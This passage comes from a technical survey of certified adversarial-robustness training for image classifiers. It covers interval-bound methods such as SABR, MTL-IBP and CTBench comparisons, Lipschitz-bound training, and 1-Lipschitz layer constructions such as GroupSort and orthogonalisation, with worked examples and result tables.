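A weaker attack makes the result unsound. Suppose the attack changes only x₁ and stops at (1.1, 0.5). The centre of the small box is then (1.05, 0.5), and the lowest margin is 1.45 − 2 · 0.65 = 0.15. The true worst case lies outside the box, so the training loss of 0.62 is below the worst-case loss of 0.64.

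On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for the IBP training of Shi and colleagues. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy from 48.9% to 52.4% but certified accuracy only from 35.0% to 35.1%. Müller and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the clean loss at 2/255, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. This fits their explanation that smaller boxes reduce the conflict with clean accuracy.

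### MTL-IBP and other mixtures

A simpler way to weaken the restriction is to compute the interval loss on the full perturbation set and give it less weight. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, with the loss

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

Unlike the weighted sum of Gowal and colleagues, it uses the loss at an attacked image instead of the unchanged image, and it holds α constant throughout training. In the example network, the interval loss is 0.74, and the loss under the weak attack that changes only x₁ is 0.51. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 0.63, again below the true worst-case loss of 0.64.

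De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient moves it continuously, and always upwards, from the attack loss to the interval loss. SABR qualifies, with τ as the coefficient. So do two further mixtures they tested: CC-IBP, which averages the score differences before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the two losses:

(attack loss)^(1 − α) · (interval loss)^α.

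After careful tuning, all four gave similar results on larger datasets, which suggests that the choice of coefficient matters more than the exact formula. On the reduced ImageNet photographs, Exp-IBP reached 13.3% certified accuracy at 1/255, about twice the 6.1% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with IBP.

The best coefficient does not always bring the training loss closest to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using a slow verifier to compute a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss. At 2/255, the networks with the best balance of clean and robust loss had training losses above this bound, so a more accurate estimate of the worst case does not explain why they were better. At 8/255, the best networks had training losses below the bound, which is less conclusive because the true worst-case loss may also be below it.

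*TAPS* (2023) propagates intervals through the network's first layers, then runs an attack on the remaining layers, searching within the box that the intervals produced. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

### Branch and bound after training

The verifier usually works by branch and bound. It first computes a sound lower bound on each score difference, often with linear relaxations. If all the bounds are positive, the image is certified, and if an attack finds a misclassified input, the image cannot be certified. If neither happens, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit inactive and one with it active. The unit is linear in both cases, so its relaxation error disappears and the bounds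 usually tighten. The verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot settle, and the image is certified once every case has positive bounds. With enough time the procedure always reaches an answer, but the number of cases can double with each split, so in practice verifiers run under a time limit and count undecided images as uncertified.

Whether verification finishes depends largely on how many ReLUs can change state. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that interval bounds left 1.2% of ReLUs undecided in an IBP-trained network, 3.7% in a SABR-trained one and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. SABR makes verification slightly harder than IBP does but gives much better accuracy, while adversarial training leaves far too many cases to check.

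Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) used *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training, to measure how much each method depends on the verifier. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for three ways of computing bounds, with adversarial accuracy in the last column.

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Branch and bound | Adversarial accuracy |
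|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy when its networks are verified with branch and bound, but almost none when they are verified with the interval bounds used in its training loss. For an adversarially trained network with 72.4% adversarial accuracy, the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The choice of branch-and-bound program matters little, since two leading ones disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 test images at this radius.

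### CTBench: the same conditions for every method

Papers on new methods had usually copied older methods' scores from earlier publications, which used different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. CTBench trains every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation. All the certified methods use the initialisation and additional penalties of Shi and colleagues, and training length is fixed for each dataset and radius. The verifier has 1,000 seconds per image. Mao and colleagues also corrected the batch normalisation, because some earlier programs changed its statistics between the attack and the loss calculation. They then tuned each method separately.

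Most certified accuracies rose, and the older methods often gained most. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified error was 6.90%, against 6.38% for the best newer methods, a relative difference of 8.15%. When the methods were compared under the same conditions, the errors were 6.20% and 6.05%, a relative difference of 2.48%. Most of IBP's improvement here came from tuning. With its published settings, the new code lowered its error only to 6.82%, and better settings lowered it to 6.20%.

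The newer methods' advantage over IBP nearly vanished on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where IBP certified 35.28% of the images and MTL-IBP 35.41%. Results for either method varied by more than this difference between training runs. At 2/255 the newer methods were still clearly better, with MTL-IBP certifying 64.41% and IBP 55.99%.

The six methods compared also tended to fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, this number would have been about 766. Some images thus seem to be hard for this whole family of methods, and switching to another method in the family would do little to help certify them.

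### Comparing the whole trade-off

A single pair of scores can still mislead, because every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which no other setting raises one accuracy without lowering the other. To find these fronts, they ran three searches of 100 tuning trials each for every method and benchmark. The search program used the results so far to choose the next settings, and it varied general settings such as the learning rate along with τ, α and κ.

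Branch and bound was too slow to run on every trial, so the search scored certified accuracy with faster bounds, and a complete verifier then checked selected settings from the front. At 8/255, the faster bounds ranked the settings in almost the same order as the final scores. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, however, the rank correlation with the final scores was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better settings.

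The next table compares the 2025 CTBench scores with points that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their 2026 fronts to match or improve on those scores. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean, 2025 | Certified, 2025 | Clean, 2026 | Certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
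| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 22.14 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 20.96 | 42.10 | 27.42 |
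| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its CTBench results, so earlier comparisons had understated its performance. SABR gained most on Tiny ImageNet. At both small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP form the combined Pareto front, with SABR ahead where clean accuracy is high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high.

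At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP, the oldest, is among the best when clean accuracy matters most, with one setting reaching 62.2% clean and 28.3% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP achieved the highest certified accuracy in the study, 35.74%, which is less than a percentage point above the 35.0% that Shi and colleagues reported for IBP in 2021. Certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 seems to have reached a similar ceiling, since retuned IBP certified 94.00% of the images and none of the other three methods did better.

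These scores probably overestimate performance on new images, because the search chose the settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the fronts from tuning on the test set were strictly better for every method, and at 8/255 they were better almost everywhere. Setting images aside may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the gap. CTBench had also tuned on its evaluation images, as had De Palma and colleagues, so the bias affects most published scores in this area.

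Kaulen and colleagues also found that longer time limits hardly changed which settings looked best. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts almost unchanged. At 2/255, this cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds. A longer limit lets the verifier certify a few more images, so scores obtained with different limits are not directly comparable.

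### Adding a teacher network

In AD-CERT, an already trained network provides the target for the attack part of the loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher by adversarial training. A second network of the same architecture then learns to give, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the unchanged ones. The loss is

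(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on attacked x) + α · (interval loss),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Ordinary attack training always rewards a larger margin. Matching the teacher's probabilities instead sets a finite target for every score difference, which may make the loss easier to minimise.

AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. These certified scores exceed the best that Kaulen and colleagues found by at most half a percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 28.19%, above the CTBench scores that served as its main baselines but below the 30.67% of retuned MTL-IBP.

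AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST, an earlier method that also uses a teacher, depends heavily on the set-up too. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and largely the same settings, AD-CERT certified 5.4 points more at 2/255. Its lead over CC-DIST's published score of 64.60% is only half a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap.

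At 8/255, SortNet certified 40.39% of the CIFAR-10 images, well above any of these methods, with 54.84% clean accuracy. It uses a specialized architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than the ℓ∞ distance between inputs. At 2/255 it certified only 56.94%, well below SABR and MTL-IBP.

### Choosing a method and its settings

The choice of training method depends first on the time available for verification. If there is only time for one pass of interval or CROWN-IBP bounds per image, IBP and CROWN-IBP are the safer choices, as the comparison of verifiers at 2/255 shows. With minutes per image and a small radius, SABR suits users who prioritize clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP suits those who want to certify the most images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP is a reasonable start because it trains faster and the alternatives add little. The 300 trials on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 96 hours for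 IBP and about 230 hours each for SABR and MTL-IBP.

The coefficient should rise with the radius. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list settings from their fronts with α between 0.001 and 0.002 for MTL-IBP and τ between 0.01 and 0.03 for SABR. At 8/255, α is between 0.2 and 0.5 and τ between 0.3 and 0.5. They searched no values above 0.5, and some of the best settings are at that limit, so larger values are worth trying at large radii. CTBench used τ = 0.7 for SABR at 8/255.

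Other settings also matter, and they interact, so varying one coefficient while leaving the rest at published values can miss better combinations. At 2/255, the listed settings for SABR and MTL-IBP use an attack radius two to three times the radius to be certified, and compute the training bounds for a radius 8% to 55% larger than the one to be certified. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the share of clean loss is worth tuning first.

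A sound procedure is to tune on images held out from training, with a verification limit of about 100 seconds per image when comparing settings, and to run the long verification only once, on the test set, for the final network. If computing time is short, Kaulen and colleagues advise lowering the verification limit before reducing the number of trials. They found standard deviations of up to half a point across training runs that differed only in the random seed, so a lead smaller than that in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

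## Estimating the Lipschitz constant and penalising it in training

Interval bounds suit ℓ∞ changes but fit ℓ2 changes badly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the corners of the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball are √3072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Certified training for ℓ2 distance therefore relies mostly on the margin certificate, which needs an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. The methods in this section compute this bound from unconstrained weights and use the training loss to keep it small.

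### The product bound

A network applies its layers one after another, so the constants of the layers limit the constant of the whole. Suppose the first layer f has the constant L₁ and the second layer g has the constant L₂. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step for each layer shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The bias b does not affect it because it shifts both outputs equally. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

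Luo and colleagues list similar rules for networks with branches. If the network sums the outputs of two branches, their constants add up, and if it places the outputs side by side, the constants combine to √(L₁² + L₂²). A residual block, which adds a layer's input to its output, therefore has a constant of at most 1 + L, where L is the layer's constant. They also tighten the constants of the sigmoid activation function and the softmax function to 1/4 and 1/2. Earlier papers had used 1 for both, which was a valid bound but made the product larger than necessary.

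In the example network from the earlier sections, the product bound equals the margin's true Lipschitz constant. The first layer has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and stretches every vector by √2. The margin h₂ − 2h₁ applies the weight vector (−2, 1), which has length √5, to the hidden units. The product is √2 · √5 = √10 ≈ 3.16, so the certified radius is again 0.5/3.16 = 0.158.

The product of spectral norms can be a poor bound even for a simple two-layer ReLU network. Suppose the first layer is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the last layer has weights (0, 1), so the output depends only on the second hidden unit. The spectral norms are 2 and 1, so the bound is 2. But the output is ReLU(0.5x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so every certified radius is four times too small. The product can be exact only if each layer responds most strongly to the direction that the layers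 before it stretch most, and here the last layer gives that direction zero weight.

These mismatches multiply in deep networks. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed the product for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way and got 1.5 billion. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the usual benchmark for this dataset, would require a margin of about 300 million. Adversarial training reduced the product to about 23,000, which was still too large to certify any test image.

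Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated what makes the bound loose in a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images. The product of the norms was about 40 times the steepest gradient they found anywhere. That gradient was only 1.13 times the steepest one near a typical image, and the radius it implied there was 1.82 times smaller than the smallest adversarial change that an attack found. These ratios are rough because both the gradients and the attacks come from searches, but they suggest that multiplying the norms loosened the bound far more in this network than using one constant for the whole input space.

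### Power iteration

Computing a spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so most methods estimate it by power iteration. One starts from a random vector u and repeats

u ← WᵀWu / ‖WᵀWu‖,

taking ‖Wu‖ as the estimate. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction of W by the square of the factor by which W stretches that direction. The most stretched direction soon dominates. For diag(2, 0.5) and a start with equal parts of both directions, the first estimate is 1.46 and the next is 1.996, close to the true value of 2. Convergence takes longer when the two largest factors are nearly equal. The estimates approach the norm from below, so a certificate is sound only if the final run has converged.

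A convolution is also a linear layer, but its matrix is too large to write down. For 32 by 32 positions with 32 input and 32 output channels, the matrix would have over a billion entries. Power iteration needs only the products Wu and Wᵀv, which can be computed by running the convolution and its transpose. Tsuzuku and colleagues simplified this further by using the fact that the gradient of ½‖Wu‖² with respect to u is WᵀWu, so the software that computes gradients for training can carry out the iteration for any linear layer. The same method can treat a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as a single layer, which avoids multiplying two separate norms.

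During training, one round per step is usually enough if the program keeps u from the previous step, because the weights change little between steps. This adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch. After training, the weights are fixed, so a single long run gives a bound that applies to every image.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep every layer's constant near 1. If W is an orthogonal matrix, WᵀW equals the identity matrix I and the spectral norm is exactly 1. They therefore used the penalty

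(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Minimising it fully after each training step would take too long, so they made a single correction,

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ of W to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which raises values between 0 and 1 and lowers those slightly above 1. With the paper's CIFAR-10 setting of β = 0.0003, one step lowers a singular value of 2 only to 1.998. The corrections must therefore add up over many steps, while the classification loss also keeps changing the weights.

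Convolutions and residual blocks needed separate changes. A convolution reuses each input value at several positions, so Cisse and colleagues divided its output by the square root of the number of reuses. In residual blocks they replaced the sum of the branches with a weighted average, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every branch does. For the last layer they used only ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights.

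Cisse and colleagues measured singular values close to 1 in their trained networks, but small excesses multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers had a spectral norm of 1.05, the product would be 3.9. They computed no certificates and tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations whose norm was about 1% of the image's, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 95.6% to 96.3%.

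The benefit disappeared under a stronger attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues used an iterative method by Carlini and Wagner to attack networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, a Parseval network had 17.9% accuracy, a network with a direct penalty on its spectral norms had 20.4%, and an ordinary network with weight decay had 21.0%. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales the units and so undoes the effect of a penalty on the weights alone. Neither penalty encourages a large margin, either.

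### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues built the certificate into the loss. Their Lipschitz-margin training computes the product bound L, including batch normalisation, and adds

√2 · c · L

to the score of every wrong class before computing the cross-entropy. Here c is the radius to be certified. The correct class still has the highest score after this addition only if the margin certificate holds at radius c. Training can lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing L, since the gradient also passes through L to the weights.

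In the example network, the pair of scores has Lipschitz constant L = 2.83, so setting c = 0.1 adds 0.4 to the wrong score. This lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.64. The true worst-case loss for ℓ2 changes of length 0.1 is 0.61. Bounding the score difference directly, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did in their experiments, gives exactly this value.

In the small network for 28-by-28-pixel images, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. It also made the bound much tighter, with the product only 1.42 times the steepest gradient found. On SVHN, a 16-layer residual network's accuracy under the attack of size 0.5 rose to 55.1%, while its clean accuracy fell by two points. Its median certified radius was only 0.029. The method was weak for ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ2 radius of 1.02 covers ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.036, whereas a slower method by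 Wong and Kolter had certified 0.1 for more than 94% of the images with the same network.

### GloRo: an extra class for abstaining

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, gave the network an additional output that means "not certified". If j is the class with the highest score, the score of this extra class is

max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + ε · Kᵢⱼ),

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢⱼ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between scores i and j. This is the highest level a rival could reach, relative to the winner, within distance ε. If the winner's score is higher still, the prediction is certified, and otherwise the network abstains. In the example network at ε = 0.1, the extra score is 1 + 0.316, below the winning score of 1.5. At ε = 0.2 it is 1.632, and the network abstains.

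The extra class is never the correct label in training, so the ordinary classification loss already penalises uncertified predictions. Leino and colleagues got better results by taking the cross-entropy of the original scores and adding λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities with and without the extra class. GloRo adds a single score, set by the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one, whereas Lipschitz-margin training raises the score of every wrong class, however far behind it is.

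On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, GloRo reached 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier deterministic method certified 51.3%. Randomized smoothing certified 64.2% but took over ten hours for the 10,000 test images, whereas GloRo took 0.4 seconds. Leino and colleagues did not recommend their method for ℓ∞ distance, where they found the corresponding product bound loose.

These results countered Hein and Andriushchenko's old objection to global constants. Leino and colleagues also countered it with a theoretical argument. Suppose local constants certify a finite set of images at radius ε. Any two of these images with different predictions must lie more than 2ε apart, because the balls of radius ε around them cannot overlap. A classifier can therefore place its decision boundary midway between images with different predictions. If its score is the distance to this boundary, a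 global constant of 1 certifies all the images.

The argument proves that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it or that the product bound will be tight for it. In the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues, the product bound was 15.8, while a search showed that the true global constant was at least 11.0. Using 11.0 in the certificate would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, so calculating the global constant exactly would have gained at most about six points. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), which extends the abstention class to guarantees about the top k classes, also notes that a loose product can make such networks reject more inputs than necessary. Around individual test images, the search found constants that averaged only 3.7, so a good local bound might help this network more than the ratios for the smaller network suggested.

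### Box constraint propagation

*Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) had already combined Lipschitz and interval reasoning to make the bound depend on the input. Its method, box constraint propagation (BCP), carries a ball and a box through the network. At each layer, the ball is centred on the layer's values for the unperturbed input, and its radius is ε times the product of the spectral norms of the layers up to that point. The box gives each unit a lower and an upper limit.

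At a linear layer, BCP has two ways to limit how far a unit can move. It can multiply the length of the unit's row of weights by the radius of the incoming ball, or it can apply the interval rule to the incoming box. It keeps the tighter limit at each end. (The formula that Lee and colleagues print has the maximum and minimum swapped, which would keep the looser limits. Huang and colleagues give it correctly.)

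BCP finds the lowest score difference among the inputs to the last layer that lie in both the ball and the box. The search starts at the point in the ball where the difference is lowest. It moves every coordinate outside the box back to the edge and stretches the remaining ones until the point is on the ball's surface again. Lee and colleagues proved that repeating this finds the exact minimum in fewer rounds than there are units.

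The box tightens the bound for the network with the first layer diag(2, 0.5). The ball grows to radius 2ε, but the second hidden unit's row has length 0.5, so the box limits that unit's change to 0.5ε. The last layer depends only on that unit, so BCP recovers the true constant of 0.5.

On trained networks, the box reduced the possible shift in the scores by an average of 55% on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. BCP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.3%, about the same as the 50.9% of the linear relaxation by Wong and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was over five points higher and its training more than 12 times faster. On Tiny ImageNet, BCP certified 20.1% of the test images, while Lipschitz-margin training and IBP produced classifiers that assigned every image to the same class.

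### Local Lipschitz bounds

BCP still multiplies the full spectral norms to get its ball. Huang and colleagues make these norms local too. They use interval bounds to find hidden units whose output stays constant throughout the perturbation set, such as a ReLU whose input is always negative. Such a unit passes on no change, so one can delete its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced norms never exceeds the global product.

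In the diag(2, 0.5) network at the input (−1, 1), the first hidden unit stays inactive under small changes to the input. Removing it leaves only the row (0, 0.5) in the first layer, which lowers the product from 2 to the correct 0.5. At (1, 1) both units are active and the product remains 2. To make more units constant, Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a learned upper threshold. With a cap of 1, the first unit is also constant near (1, 1), because its input of about 2 is above the cap.

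One could also exploit units that stay active, since the layers on either side of them then merge into a single matrix. Huang and colleagues decided against this because it splits the network into several terms whose bounds can add up to more than the global product.

The norms now differ from image to image, so each image needs its own power iteration. Huang and colleagues started each iteration from the vectors stored on the previous pass through the data and ran two rounds per step. When they started from random vectors, two rounds gave 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy, because the short runs underestimated the norms and the loss did not reflect how steep the network had become. Certified accuracy was 51.6% with ten rounds from random vectors and 54.3% with two rounds from stored vectors.

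The table gives the percentage accuracies that Huang and colleagues collected for one architecture on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255. MaxMin is an activation function that takes hidden values in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair.

| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ReLU | 33.0 | 23.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | ReLU | 63.1 | 38.1 |
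| Linear relaxation (Wong and colleagues) | ReLU | 60.1 | 50.9 |
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7 | 51.3 |
| BCP with local bounds | ReLU | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| BCP with local bounds | MaxMin | 77.4 | 60.7 |

Training with local bounds raised BCP's certified accuracy from 51.3% to 54.3% in the best of three runs and 54.0% on average. Applying the bounds only after training with plain BCP raised it to 51.8%, so most of the gain came from using them during training. An epoch with local bounds took 70 seconds, compared with 26 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo.

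The activation function mattered more than the choice of bound. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised GloRo's certified accuracy by nine points, so much of GloRo's lead over BCP in the original comparison came from MaxMin. Leino and colleagues reported that GloRo matched or beat BCP even with ReLU, but in this table GloRo with ReLU is two points behind BCP.

### The weight of a penalty

A penalty on the Lipschitz constant must be weighted against the classification loss. If the weight is too small, the bound grows and the certified radii shrink, and if it is too large, the network loses accuracy. Huang and colleagues observed this trade-off with an additional loss that encourages constant units. On Tiny ImageNet, a weight of 0.01 raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, but a weight of 0.1 gave only 19.8% and lowered clean accuracy by almost two points. Lipschitz-margin training has no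 separate weight, but its radius c has a similar effect. For a very large c, the best classifier gives the same output for every image.

No penalty weight guarantees a particular Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that in a Parseval network, the classification loss pulls the weight matrices away from orthogonality while the penalty pulls them back, so training need not end with orthogonal matrices. The resulting certificates can still be sound if they use a bound computed from the final weights. During training, however, the loss depends on an estimate that changes at every step and can be too low when the power iteration is short.

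The alternative is to build each layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, whatever weights training produces. One such network, with orthogonal convolutions and the MaxMin activation function, reached 59.2% certified accuracy in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, slightly above GloRo with the same activation function.

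## Building layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1. The certified ℓ2 radius of an image is then at least its margin divided by √2. To keep each layer's constant at or below 1, training adjusts parameters that can take any value, and a fixed formula converts them into weights that satisfy the limit. The formulas differ in how much computation they need and in how close the trained network's Lipschitz constant comes to the bound of 1 used in the certificate.

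### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, which power iteration estimates. The resulting matrix never stretches a vector, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. But the division scales all directions by the same factor, so only the most stretched direction is sure to end with a scaling factor of 1. The matrix diag(2, 0.5) from the previous section becomes diag(1, 0.25). After ten such layers, a difference between two images along the second coordinate is about a million times smaller.

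Gradients shrink in the same way. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix as it moves from the output back to the input. In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, no layer can increase the gradient's norm, so later steps cannot restore any norm lost at one layer. This gradient attenuation slows learning in the early layers and loosens the product bound. For example, the bound for diag(1, 0.25) followed by diag(0.25, 1) is 1, but together they multiply every vector by 0.25.

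Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. All their singular values equal 1, so they preserve the length of signals and gradients, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. The signed distance to the decision boundary, the ideal score for certifying a two-class classifier, has such a gradient.

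Spectral normalisation also allows all singular values to reach 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in training. They tested both kinds of layer by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest gap that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between its average outputs on the two sets, so networks that make better use of the permitted slope find a larger gap. With the MaxMin activation, three-layer networks reached 1.36 on MNIST under spectral normalisation and 2.16 with orthogonal weights, and 1.62 and 2.08 on CIFAR-10.

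### Activation functions that keep the gradient's length

Orthogonal weights are of limited use if the activation function between them shortens the gradient. ReLU passes the gradient only through active units. The absolute value function shows what this costs. In an ordinary network,

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches it by √2. The last layer adds the two units with weights (1, 1), whose spectral norm is also √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 makes both layers 1-Lipschitz but changes the output to |x|/2, whose slope is half the bound used in the certificate.

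No other arrangement of such layers produces |x| either. Anil and colleagues proved that a network is linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, it applies an increasing 1-Lipschitz activation to each unit separately, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, so the theorem rules it out. The proof works backwards from the output, using the fact that no layer can lengthen the gradient, so every layer must preserve its length. A ReLU layer does this only if every unit that affects the output is active, in which case the ReLU changes nothing and the linear layers on either side merge into one. Repeating the argument reduces the network to a linear function.

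ReLU networks trained to classify MNIST digits with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 showed the same tension. Their steepest slope was only about 8. In the worst case, about 10% of their units were active on all the training data, so those units acted linearly on it.

MaxMin only sorts its inputs in pairs, so it reorders the entries of the gradient without changing its length. A network with MaxMin between two linear layers can compute the absolute value. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer, with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), returns |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1.

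MaxMin is the smallest case of GroupSort, which splits the units into groups of any size and sorts each group. FullSort puts all the units in one group. Anil and colleagues compared the activations on a cone-shaped function with slope 1, where the best possible score is 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and FullSort 1.00. With 512 inputs and seven layers, the scores were 0.49, 0.88 and 1.00. But FullSort is often harder to train, and most later 1-Lipschitz image networks use MaxMin.

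GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. The proof builds the maximum of two functions by running their networks side by side and sorting the two outputs. After the first layer, it requires the absolute values of each unit's weights to sum to at most 1, instead of limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix. The construction fails under a spectral limit because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral limits, which are used for ℓ2 certificates, can approximate the same functions.

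MaxMin may not be the best activation for 1-Lipschitz networks. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes an activation whose graph rises, falls and rises again like the letter N. However, Prach (2025) reports in *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* that removing a proved weakness of the usual activation hardly improved robust classifiers in practice, so something other than the activation seems to limit them.

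### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

Björck orthogonalisation starts from any matrix A and repeats

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

Each round changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. This is the Parseval network correction with β = 0.5 instead of 0.0003. Anil and colleagues apply it inside the network, so the layer uses the corrected matrix and the training gradient passes through the correction. They found that two or three rounds per step were enough during training, and ran 15 or more at the end. Scaling A first so that no singular value exceeds 1 makes it safe to stop early, because the values then approach 1 from below. Each round multiplies full matrices, which takes a lot of computation for wide layers.

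The Cayley transform reaches an orthogonal matrix in one step. From free parameters θ one forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. Then

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

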